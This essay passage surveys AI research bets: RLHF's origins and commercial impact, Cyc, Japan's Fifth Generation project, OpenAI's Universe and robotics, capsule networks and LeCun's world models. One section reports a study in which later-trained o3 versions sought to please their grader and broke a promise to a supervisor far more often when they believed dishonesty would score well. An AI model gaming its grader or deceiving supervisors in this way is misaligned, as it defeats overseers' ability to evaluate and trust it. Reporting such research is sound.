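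Other researchers had replaced approval signals with comparisons before Christiano, Leike and colleagues combined the approach with deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Christiano and his colleagues say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, which dealt with much simpler tasks. The new part of the bet was that the method would scale and need little enough human time to be practical.

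"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested learning from human feedback on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, with the true reward hidden from the system. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds to choose between them. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as ones trained on the true reward. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the system learned something in most of them and beat ordinary reinforcement learning in a driving game, but it never got past the first level of Qbert.

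In the most famous result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which one author made in under an hour. The task had no predefined score to compare the result against. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost only about $25 in computing and $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also gave an early warning of how the method could fail. When all the comparisons were collected at the start of training rather than throughout, the program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally indefinitely.

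Applying the method to language took longer than Paul Christiano, who led the work at OpenAI, had hoped. He recalled in early 2023 that a mid-2017 prototype, which used an older kind of language model, hadn't looked promising enough to scale up. He had planned to finish a proper version in the first half of 2018, a schedule he later called about 2.5 times too optimistic. His colleague Geoffrey Irving was more convinced that language models were the right thing to work on, and Irving's team completed the first such project in 2019.

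The next year, Stiennon and colleagues collected about 64,800 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. In 61% of cases, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this feedback to those written by the original posters. For a model ten times the size that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from the feedback models' longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their scores by about 5 percentage points, but people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model to the human ones about 65% of the time.

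In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues then moved from one task to almost anything a customer might ask. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked its outputs. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should draw only on the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

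ChatGPT followed within the year. Since then, developers have added a great deal of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automated grader checks the output, for example by running tests on code. This suits tasks with a right answer. Human preferences are still useful for tasks without one, such as choosing between two poems about an optimistic goldfish, an example Lambert gives in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. RLHF is therefore a smaller part of training than in 2022, although the newer method keeps its basic structure of training a model towards high scores.

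### What Christiano expected from it

In the same 2023 retrospective, Christiano explained why he worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. In his view, the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to act in ways they judge well. He expected simple versions to run into trouble and perhaps fail altogether, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it could overpower its overseers, then change its behavior too abruptly for anyone to correct it.

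Christiano was more interested in fixing these problems than in RLHF itself. Proposed fixes included iterated amplification, which uses AI assistants to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, and debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. But he recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for much more mundane reasons, so they had little interest in what might go wrong with it. Building RLHF would answer that objection and supply the parts that amplification and debate needed.

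By this account, RLHF was a contrarian bet, but its first test was unusually quick. Doubters thought it would need too much human labour, and Christiano and colleagues could check that within months by counting the comparisons it required. Hinton, by contrast, had waited decades for computers that could give his idea a fair trial. The account is Christiano's own recollection, written after ChatGPT and after he had turned out to be right, though he says he first wrote about the approach in 2015 and he volunteers several mistakes.

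He had expected debate and related methods, the next step after RLHF, to start giving interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and thinks he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He considers this the best argument that the RLHF work did not have much impact. If the follow-up methods needed much larger models, he could have waited for other people to build RLHF and spent the time on approaches that work at a smaller scale.

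He also rejected the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and thought that each project should show how it addresses an important failure.

### Whether it sped up commercial AI

Some people who worry about advanced AI think RLHF did more harm than good because it turned language models into products, which attracted money for building stronger ones. A critic who replied to Christiano's retrospective estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as roughly $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic gave RLHF most of the credit, calling it the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

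Christiano replied that ChatGPT also had a better underlying model, was built for conversation, and was easy for anybody to use. He added that people hadn't noticed how good language models already were, and would have found out soon anyway. He thought that training on good example conversations, without reinforcement learning, would have had a very similar effect.

The experiments give the critic some support on this last point. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons with their baseline trained by imitation alone. But the comparison isn't quite fair to imitation, because InstructGPT had the contractors' rankings as well as their example answers. Stiennon and colleagues say that they couldn't afford to test what the same effort spent on good examples would have achieved, which is close to the experiment needed to settle the matter.

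The critic later pointed to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft built into its Bing search engine in early 2023, which was often hostile to users. If Microsoft trained it without RLHF, as an outside observer guessed, imitation was evidently a poor substitute. But earlier models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as Sydney did, so Microsoft may just have trained it badly. Sydney is weak evidence either way, because it was only one product and nobody outside Microsoft knew in detail how it was trained.

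The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so the $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano was happy to accept that figure. He guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, AI able to match people in all areas would arrive one to four weeks later, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano put his own contribution from 2017 to 2020, including early work on training language models, at a few days. These are all rough guesses, and they leave out other effects that worried the critic, such as having more companies in the race and making regulation harder.

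Much of the rest of the argument was about whether someone else would soon have done the work anyway. Christiano had no doubt that they would, once it mattered commercially. He believed that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have come up with RLHF or something equally good. The critic didn't count Schulman as independent, because Schulman also had safety motives and might have listened to a strong argument against the project. The critic wanted an example of a team with no connection to Christiano, and could find none. The critic knew of only one other laboratory focused on building more capable models that had set up its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. This was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind also trained language models with RLHF in 2022, but Irving had moved there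 from OpenAI, so it wasn't clearly independent either.

The published record suggests that someone else would have come up with the idea of RLHF without the OpenAI team. Akrour's group had most of it in 2012. Stiennon and colleagues cite a 2019 project by Florian Böhm and others, who trained a reward model on ratings of 2,500 news summaries and then used it to train a summariser. Even the 2024 essay *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* concedes that someone else would probably have invented the method. However, Böhm's group may have borrowed from the 2017 work, and a product would have required much more than a paper on summaries. It seems very likely that, without the OpenAI team's work, someone would still have built a chatbot with RLHF eventually, but it is much less clear whether they would have done so by 2022.

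If others would have done the work anyway, its backers deserve less blame for any harm, but also less credit for the benefits. The critic complained that defenders of RLHF research had argued both that it wouldn't have happened without them and that it would. Christiano can avoid this contradiction because he claims only that doing the work early let researchers start sooner on the next problem. How much that helped depends on how well they used the extra time.

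*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, objects to this whole line of defence. It argues that speeding up public progress towards human-level AI is obviously bad for anyone who sees a serious chance of catastrophe. It accepts that exceptional circumstances might justify doing so, but says it isn't enough that others will probably do the same work soon. This seems right as a warning, since everyone in a race can make the same excuse, but it doesn't show that holding back would have delayed progress long enough to matter.

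### Which kind of success

RLHF clearly succeeded if the measure is adoption, but companies might have found it worth paying for even if it did not help with alignment. Lambert notes that in practice people use RLHF to maximise a model's performance on specific skills, rather than to measure how well the model fits particular values.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback also did well on usefulness, with some limits. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned their model, InstructGPT, to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The model was also too obedient. When users asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

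The hardest measure of RLHF's success is progress on aligning more capable systems, which was Christiano's reason for starting the work. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems, though they valued the quick feedback it gave on what works. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is aligned in the sense he cares about if it is "trying to do what we want it to do". A high score from human raters doesn't establish this, because a model trying to help and a model trying to get a high score will give the same answers as long as the raters reward helpful ones.

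Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model is trying to please its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite style. The other set swapped the two preferences. If a model's code follows the grader's supposed preference in both cases, the model is trying to please the grader. The two preferences had to conflict because a model told only about the grader's might assume that everyone else shared it.

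Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The results changed much less over the run when the documents put two other parties in conflict, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the growing tendency to give way was specific to the grader.

The team then repeated the test with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using the tool. This is how often it broke the promise:

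| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than any other when it predicted that honesty would score well, and the least honest otherwise. The choice was often explicit in its written reasoning. Anyone who had tested it under only one of these conditions would have badly misjudged it.

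This is fairly strong evidence about that training run, but it bears only indirectly on RLHF. The graders were automated rather than human, and the released o3 had safety training that these versions lacked. Højmark and colleagues studied only one run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the trend was weaker on some of those tasks. Training with human raters might produce the same habit, since a model would also get more reward by working out what they like, but this experiment didn't test that.

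It does show that training towards high scores can produce, in a real model, the kind of failure that Christiano worried about. He had also predicted that working systems would make such failures easier to study, so he could count the result in favour of his original case. This makes the bet rather hard to lose, since RLHF gets credit if it works and also if it fails in an instructive way. The bet is still unresolved by a stricter test, which is whether researchers can build on RLHF to supervise systems whose work people can't check.

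## Confident bets that failed, and the winners' other bets

Douglas Lenat pursued one idea for about as long as Geoffrey Hinton did, and probably with as much determination. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand in a form a computer could reason with. He led it until he died in 2023, without reaching the general intelligence he was aiming for. People usually cite Hinton as the lesson in persistence, but Lenat's case is easier to check in one respect because he kept publishing forecasts.

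### Why Lenat wrote down common sense

Lenat's confidence came from two earlier programs. For his doctorate at Stanford in the 1970s he wrote AM, the Automated Mathematician, which started with about a hundred concepts from set theory and some 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It got as far as prime numbers, then stopped finding anything interesting. Lenat thought the trouble was that AM couldn't invent new rules of thumb, so he built EURISKO, which could. EURISKO, with a good deal of help from him, designed the fleets that won a war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982, but after a while it also stopped finding anything interesting.

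People don't seem to get stuck in this way. Lenat thought this was because they fall back on everything else they know, often by analogy, when their specialist knowledge fails. A doctor who is stuck might think of the disease as an enemy army and try to contain it. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) applied this idea to expert systems, the programs of the time that followed a specialist's rules. These programs failed on problems their builders hadn't foreseen and took a huge amount of labour to extend. A large store of everyday knowledge might fix both faults. The program would have something to fall back on, and a person adding a new fact could copy a similar one already in the store and change the details.

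Ten years later, *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gave another reason for writing the knowledge by hand. A reader has to know roughly how big boxes and pens are to tell that "pen" means an enclosure in "the box is in the pen" and a writing tool in "the pen is in the box". A program therefore needs common sense before it can read, so it can't get that common sense by reading. Lenat's solution was to have people enter the first million or so facts, so that the program could then read and learn the rest by itself.

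This looked like a reasonable bet in 1984. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had written the year before that understanding common sense was the field's key problem. The paper that made backpropagation famous was two years away, and there was no web text to train on. Stephen Wolfram, in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls that Marvin Minsky considered Cyc one of the few AI projects of the period that made any sense. The weakest part of the case was probably the evidence from AM. Wolfram asked Lenat in the early 1980s what had gone into the program and what had come out, and was not convinced. Lenat was drawing large lessons from programs that only he could examine, and other critics complained in 1984 that nobody could rebuild AM from his description.

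Cyc's basic method does work on small examples. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) shows how Cyc could work out whether someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The relevant rules include these: people love their children, a first step is an accomplishment, people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something, and happy people smile. The program assumes that the parent is not smiling, then combines the rules two at a time until it reaches a contradiction and rejects the assumption. Each rule has exceptions, so the result is a strong argument rather than a proof, but a user can inspect every step.

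General reasoning of this kind is very slow with millions of rules, so Lenat's team added special-purpose reasoners for common kinds of problem, such as following a chain of locations from Austin to the Milky Way. Cyc had 20 of these in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

### What the forecasts said and what Cyc delivered

The unusually specific 1985 plan called for first encoding one example of each of about 400 kinds of encyclopedia article, then most of a one-volume encyclopedia with about 30,000 articles. Most articles were a paragraph long, and a worker could enter about one paragraph a day, so the work would take about 150 person-years. Each new article required dozens of new common-sense entries in 1985, but Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles this would fall to one new entry for every ten articles.

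They wrote down what would count as failure. If the first 400 examples were not within reach after a few years, it would be "time to rethink the entire project". Failing most of the other tests would have led to smaller changes. If the encyclopedia was nowhere near finished after a decade, for example, the team might need more staff, or might turn sooner to programs that could read. These responses were sensible, but together they made it hard for any result to show that the central idea was wrong.

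Lenat's later forecasts kept moving the date:

- Around 1990, he expected Cyc to start learning mainly by reading in 1994 or 1995.
- In 1995, he had very high hopes for language understanding and machine learning over the next ten years.
- In 2001, he expected the public to help Cyc reach 100 million statements by 2007.

According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Doug Lenat spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc and thought most of what remained to add belonged to specialities such as finance or cancer medicine. By then the 1985 plan was over thirty years old, and people were still adding knowledge to the system.

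In 1995 Lenat reported that the project had used about a hundred person-years and entered about a million rules. By 2023 the total was 2,000 person-years. Yuxi Liu's obituary for the project, *Cyc*, puts the final store at 30 million statements and the cost at $200 million. These totals allow a rough test of whether knowledge makes it easier to add more. The team entered about 10,000 statements per person-year up to 1995, and about 15,000 per person-year after that. The person-years also include programming, and entry probably got faster late on, when much of the new material came from customers. Even so, the rate rose by only about half over nearly three decades, far less than would be expected of a program that teaches itself.

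Recollections differ on whether Cyc overran its budget. The 1985 estimate covered only entering one encyclopedia, and Wolfram recalls that people expected from the beginning that the project would take a few thousand person-years. If he is right, Cyc took about as much work as its backers had planned but didn't do what they hoped.

Cyc did lead to some practical work. Lenat's business partners were working with the Cleveland Clinic on a system that let doctors search for patients suitable for clinical studies by typing a question in English. Another version, built for financial firms, flagged a possible case of insider dealing after inferring from an old organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who co-wrote Lenat's last paper, considers Cyc neither a success nor a failure, and points out that very few AI companies have stayed in business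 for so long.

Few outsiders could judge Cyc for themselves, because it was proprietary. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this may be why Cyc had little influence on other researchers. Wolfram wanted to try it on arithmetic word problems, which need the sort of everyday knowledge Cyc was meant to have. Lenat promised him access several times but never provided it, and eventually admitted he was worried that Wolfram would think the system was bogus. Hinton's methods were no better than Cyc for long periods, but other people could run them and check the results.

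Lenat seems to have been right that understanding language takes an enormous amount of common sense, but he was wrong about where a computer could get it. He thought facts such as "you have to be awake to eat" were too obvious for anyone to write down, so no program could find them in print. Language models picked them up from text anyway, because people's choice of words depends on such facts even when nobody states them. Wolfram suspects that a language model could now generate many of the statements Lenat's team typed in. Lenat and Marcus argued in 2023 that language models were still untrustworthy because they don't reason explicitly, and that they would do better paired with a system like Cyc. Such a pairing may yet prove useful, but Lenat's original claim was much larger.

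It is also unclear how strongly Lenat believed in the project. In 1995 he wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had begun it "knowing we had little chance of success" but seeing no alternative. This seems at odds with his forecasts. Perhaps he was sure that common sense was necessary but much less sure that he could capture it, or perhaps he became modest only later. A researcher who thinks an unlikely approach is the only option will behave much like one who expects to succeed, so decades of persistence don't show which belief a researcher held.

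### Japan's Fifth Generation

The consortium that first paid for Cyc existed because American companies and officials were afraid of Japan. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year programme to build a new kind of computer for AI. It relied on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. The plan was to run many such inferences at once on specially designed hardware. Its backers hoped this would lead to machines that could understand speech, translate languages and give expert advice.

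*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project received ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers. The funding was about twice what Liu says Cyc cost in forty years. By 1992 the engineers had built parallel machines with hundreds of processors, and an operating system and a programming language for them. But the speech and translation systems did not appear, and hardly anyone outside the project wanted the machines, partly because ordinary computers had become much faster in the meantime.

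Press reports at the time treated the project as a failure. Philip Treleaven, a computer scientist at University College London, disagreed in his June 1992 *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*. He conceded that some of the forecasts about speech had been too ambitious, but thought the project's great achievement was the plan itself, which had brought Japan's experts together, built a consensus and passed it on to industry, and changed how governments elsewhere organised research.

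Both sides can be right, since they were judging different things. A country might well gain from training engineers and getting companies to cooperate even if the machines are a dead end, but nobody needed to believe in logic programming to expect those benefits. Treleaven noted, as praise, that replacing "logic" with "neural networks" would make the 1982 plan almost identical to the plan for Japan's next big computing programme. This also suggests that what he admired had little to do with the technical bet, which is the part that tests research taste.

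Treleaven also argued that logic had been the only choice available in 1982, with neural networks "a good seven years away". That is a fair description of what a committee of experts could have agreed on, but it isn't quite true of the field. Hinton and a few others were already working on networks with several layers, and a ministry could in principle have given them a small share of the money. Few advisers would have recommended this, and a ministry that did it would have seen few results by 1992.

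Unlike the neural network researchers, the planners in Tokyo had most of the experts behind them, so their project was not really a contrarian bet. Consensus misled them, as it tends to in stories about lone visionaries. But Lenat, who distrusted the fashions of the early 1980s, also relied on logic and did no better. The two failures are not independent evidence, because both projects depended on the same approach to AI, and American funders backed Lenat's largely because the Japanese project alarmed them.

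### OpenAI's Universe and its robots

Comparing Lenat with Hinton can't isolate the effect of luck, because their projects, talent and funding also differed. It helps to look at other bets made by the same winners, such as OpenAI, which backed both scaling and RLHF. According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of an interview with the OpenAI co-founder, he remembers the early company as a loose, almost academic group in which one to three people at a time followed their own taste. A laboratory run like this makes many bets, and outsiders mostly remember the ones that worked.

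One of the others was Universe, a collection of more than a thousand games, websites and other programs that OpenAI released in December 2016. An agent received the screen as pixels and controlled a virtual keyboard and mouse, as a person would. According to TeamDay, the idea was to train one agent on all these environments together, in the hope that it would become good at tasks in general. This was attractive because people do nearly everything on a computer through the same screen, keyboard and mouse.

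In practice the agents learned from scratch by reinforcement learning, pressing keys more or less at random until something earned a reward. This can work in a simple game where points come often, but it hardly ever works for booking a flight, because random clicks almost never book one, so the agent gets no signal to learn from. By 2018 OpenAI had dropped Universe in favour of a simpler collection of games.

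Schulman now considers the idea deeply correct but perhaps a decade too early. By 2026 OpenAI was concentrating on AI that uses a person's computer for them, according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. These agents do much of what Universe's designers wanted, but they start from a language model that can already interpret the word "flight" and predict what a button labelled "search" does. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on Universe, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the team should have got a language model first, before trying to build agents.

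Universe had the right goal, but its training method was wrong or at least incomplete. Whether it counts as a good bet depends on which of the two is being judged. Many people in 2016 would have agreed that an AI able to use any computer program would be valuable, and the harder question was how to train one.

The robotics team did somewhat better before it stopped. Its members thought they could make a lot of progress with reinforcement learning and data the system generated itself. Real robots are slow and break, so the team trained its networks in simulation, and kept varying friction, object size and other features so that the networks would cope with the real world. In October 2019 it showed a robotic hand that could manipulate a Rubik's Cube, after the equivalent of 13,000 years of practice. VentureBeat reported that the hand succeeded 20% to 60% of the time, and that it could recover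 when somebody tied its fingers together or put a glove on it. A conventional algorithm worked out which turns would solve the cube, and the network learned only to carry them out.

OpenAI decided to stop the work a year later, in October 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led it, said in 2021 that a shortage of data had held the team back, while other areas had plenty. He had also come to think that pretraining, or first training a model on a large body of general data, improved a system's intelligence at about a hundredth of the cost. A spokesperson said other approaches, including RLHF, were producing faster progress.

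Zaremba said he still believed in the approach quite strongly and would probably have carried on if OpenAI had been a robotics company. His willingness to act against a conviction he still held makes this one of the more useful examples of taste in this history. OpenAI could compare several of its own projects and see which was moving fastest, whereas Lenat had only one, and his company had no obvious reason to exist without it.

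*OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) reports that Zaremba had no regrets and thought the work might resume once there were powerful enough models trained on video. OpenAI did begin rebuilding a robotics team in 2024, but Big Technology reports that by 2026 OpenAI had given up on video generation and was betting mainly on text models. Text models have also been of some use in robotics, where researchers have used them to break a person's request into steps a robot can carry out.

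This suggests that robotics in 2020 and Universe in 2016 lacked a similar thing, a model with broad prior knowledge of the world. Computer-using agents have come further, perhaps because computer screens are full of text and a failed attempt has few consequences. Neither of the original teams had identified this gap when it started. Schulman believes that, with full hindsight, a few people could have built a model as good as GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If he is right, gaps in its designers' knowledge held Universe back more than slow computers did.

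### Hinton after AlexNet

Hinton has also been wrong since he became famous. He objected mainly that the convolutional networks that won ImageNet throw away information about where things are. After detecting small patterns, such a network usually keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. This helps it recognise a face anywhere in a picture, but may also lead it to accept a jumble of eyes, nose and mouth as a face. Hinton thought that discarding this information was a serious mistake and that the brain must do something better.

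His alternative was the capsule network, which he developed over several years. Its best-known form appeared in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), written with Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst. A capsule is a small group of units that outputs a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single number. The vector's length represents the probability that an object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as position and tilt. Each low-level capsule predicts the outputs of the capsules above it. A capsule that detects a nose, for example, predicts the position of the whole face. The network strengthens the connections from the nose, eye and mouth capsules to the face capsule when their predictions agree, and weakens them when the predictions disagree.

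Capsule networks are an elegant idea with a clear link to how people see, so they score well by Ilya Sutskever's criteria. They matched the best results on handwritten digits, but got about 11% wrong on a standard set of small colour photographs, when the best convolutional networks were getting less than 4% wrong. Hinton kept revising the design, and in a 2020 talk he said the earlier versions had been wrong and the latest one was right. The field moved to transformers instead, and few people use capsules today.

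Capsules may have been unlucky. Sara Hooker used them in "The Hardware Lottery" as an example of a design that runs badly on chips built for ordinary networks. Someone may revive them on different hardware, as others revived neural networks. But Hinton had far more money, students and computing power in 2017 than in 1977, and people were eager to try anything he proposed. Capsules therefore got a much fairer test than his earlier ideas did.

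Geoffrey Hinton's most famous mistake was his forecast, at a Toronto conference in November 2016, that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. He called this completely obvious and said people should stop training radiologists, though he added that it might take ten years, a period that ended in November 2026.

The job forecast was badly wrong. Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 positions in diagnostic radiology that year, and that average pay was $520,000, up 48% from 2015. At the Mayo Clinic, which uses a lot of AI in radiology, the number of radiologists grew 55% between 2016 and 2025. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

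This defence is partly right. Programs had become very good at spotting particular conditions on scans, and Hinton had foreseen this earlier than most doctors. But his advice was about whether to train people, which depended on the timing. A new American doctor needs about five years to qualify as a radiologist, so if hospitals had followed his advice in 2016, there would have been no new radiologists from about 2021, when hospitals badly needed them. He had also treated the job as mostly reading images, but Mousa cites a study in which this took up only a little over a third of radiologists' time.

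The forecast is weak evidence about Hinton's taste in research problems, because it concerned a profession he didn't belong to and he lost nothing by being wrong. It is better evidence about his confidence. He called the forecast "completely obvious", whereas in the 1970s he had privately promised to give up on neural networks if they weren't working in six months. At least in his case, he expressed more certainty about the prediction that turned out worse.

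### LeCun's bet on world models

Yann LeCun, the developer of the convolutional network, is now making another contrarian bet. He thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, however large they get. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed building systems around a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the system's possible actions. The system could then plan by trying out actions in its model before taking them.

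Predicting every pixel of a video is hopeless, because nobody can know how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's design turns the current scene and the later scene into shorter summaries, then learns to predict the second summary from the first, so it can ignore the leaves. However, the network could turn every scene into the same summary, which would make its predictions perfect but useless. Much of the technical work has gone into preventing this. One common method produces the later scene's summary with a slowly changing copy of the network, which makes this outcome less likely.

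One of his arguments against language models is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose that each word piece a model writes has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course. The chance that an answer of n pieces stays on course is then

(1 − e)^n

With e at 1%, this is 37% for 100 pieces and less than 1% for 500. The formula is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. Models trained to reason at length often notice and fix their mistakes, and they now produce correct answers many thousands of word pieces long. These results weaken the argument, though LeCun has others, such as that a child can learn how objects behave from seeing very little.

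LeCun's own approach has produced some results. In 2025 his group at Meta trained a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it could pick up and place unfamiliar objects in laboratories that were not in its training data, succeeding 65% to 80% of the time. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company, AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in early 2026.

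OpenAI has made nearly the opposite bet. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Big Technology that the debate over how far text models can go was settled, and that these models would lead to artificial general intelligence. The two men can't both be right, though both have good records and are very sure.

In January 2025 LeCun said that the current kind of language model had perhaps three to five years left before something better replaced it, so his forecast can be checked between 2028 and 2030. It may still be hard to judge, because developers keep adding images, video, planning and practice to their language models. By 2030, LeCun and his opponents might each be able to claim that the leading system was built on their own idea.

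### When a failure was only early

Several of these verdicts would have been different a few years earlier or later. Universe looked like a plain failure in 2018 and like a good idea by 2025. Cyc probably looked more promising than neural networks in 1995, but no longer did by 2015. Any verdict on an unresolved bet depends on when it is given, as it did for neural networks in the 1990s.

| Bet | Conviction | Time held | Resources | Outcome | Date of verdict |
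|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Strong in forecasts, weaker in Lenat's recollection | 1984 to 2023 | 2,000 person-years, about $200 million | Commercial uses, no general intelligence | None agreed; largely negative by the 2020s |
| Fifth Generation | Strong and widely shared | 1982 to 1992 | ¥54.15 billion, about 100 engineers | Working machines that few people wanted | 1992, disputed |
| Universe | Unclear | About two years | One small laboratory's time | Dropped, but others reached the goal by another method | Failure in 2018, "too early" by 2025 |
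| OpenAI robotics | Strong, even at the end | About four years | A research team and a lot of simulation | Stopped for lack of data | 2020, provisional |
| Capsule networks | Strong | About a decade | Small groups at Google and Toronto | Little use | Around 2020, provisional |
| Radiology forecast | "Completely obvious" | Five to ten years | None | Demand for radiologists grew | 2021 and 2026 |
| LeCun's world models | Strong | Since 2022 | About $1 billion for his company | Unresolved | 2028 to 2030, by his own forecast |

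Some failed bets were only too early. The test is whether the original idea worked later, once a specific missing ingredient became available. Neural networks pass fairly easily, since AlexNet was an old design at a much larger scale. Universe passes only in part, because the agents that succeeded learned in a different way. Cyc hasn't passed so far. Computers have become vastly faster since 1984, and Lenat's team entered far more than the million facts he had asked for, but the program still didn't start learning on its own.

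If a prediction has no deadline, its failure can always be excused as being "too early". Vladimir Vapnik bet a dinner that people would stop using neural networks by 2005, and he lost. Without that deadline, he could have kept saying that people would soon stop using them. People whose alignment agendas have failed can also say they were too early. They may be right, but a researcher who is twenty years early may still spend a career on work that later researchers don't need. For example, the people who built computer-using agents in the 2020s could probably have done so even if Universe had never existed.

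These seven cases show that strong conviction, great ability and decades of work don't guarantee success, even for people who have succeeded before. They can't give a success rate for confident bets. Both logic-based programmes failed, and several people with famous hits also had misses, but nobody has counted all the bets that such people made. The list also has its own survivorship bias. Cyc and the Fifth Generation are on it because they were big enough for people to write their histories, and the others because their backers were already famous. When unknown researchers spend two years on an idea they are sure of and then give up, they usually leave no record to count.

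## What a success reveals about the judgement behind it

Suppose a historian interviewed every researcher whose contrarian bet had succeeded and found that all of them had strong conviction from the start. The historian would still have learned almost nothing about the chance that a researcher with strong conviction succeeds, which is what someone choosing a research direction needs to know.

### Winners who believed and believers who won

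An invented example shows how far apart the two numbers can be. A field has 100 possible directions, and 10 of them would work if somebody pursued them for 20 years. Forty directions have believers, who stay for the full 20 years, while everybody else quits early. Belief is unrelated to merit, so 4 of the 10 good directions and 36 of the 90 bad ones have believers.

| | Would work | Would not work | Total |
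|---|---|---|---|
| Has believers | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Has no believers | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

After 20 years, four of the 40 directions that had believers have succeeded and 36 have failed. Six more directions would have succeeded, but nobody worked on them long enough to find out, so they look just like the bad ones.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability, gives the chance that a believed direction is a good one:

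P(good | believed) = P(believed | good) × P(good) / P(believed) = 0.4 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.1

A direction picked at random also has a 10% chance of being good, so an observer can't infer a direction's merit from the fact that people believe in it. But no direction succeeded here without believers, because conviction causes success by keeping people at work.

Even a complete record of the failures wouldn't show whether the believers had good taste or just persisted longer. If 40 of 100 research directions had believers, and 10% of those succeeded while none of the other 60 did, either explanation would fit. The fair comparison is with people who persisted equally long without conviction, perhaps because they had a permanent job or a patient funder. If conviction only keeps people working, and such people worked on 30 of the other 60 directions for 20 years, about 3 would succeed, which is again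 10%.

Conviction may well carry some information in real fields, so the next table varies how well the believers choose while keeping the number of directions they believe in at 40.

| Good directions with believers | Bad directions with believers | Chance that a believed direction works | Winners who believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 38 of 90 | 5% | All |
| 4 of 10 | 36 of 90 | 10% | All |
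| 8 of 10 | 32 of 90 | 20% | All |
| 10 of 10 | 30 of 90 | 25% | All |

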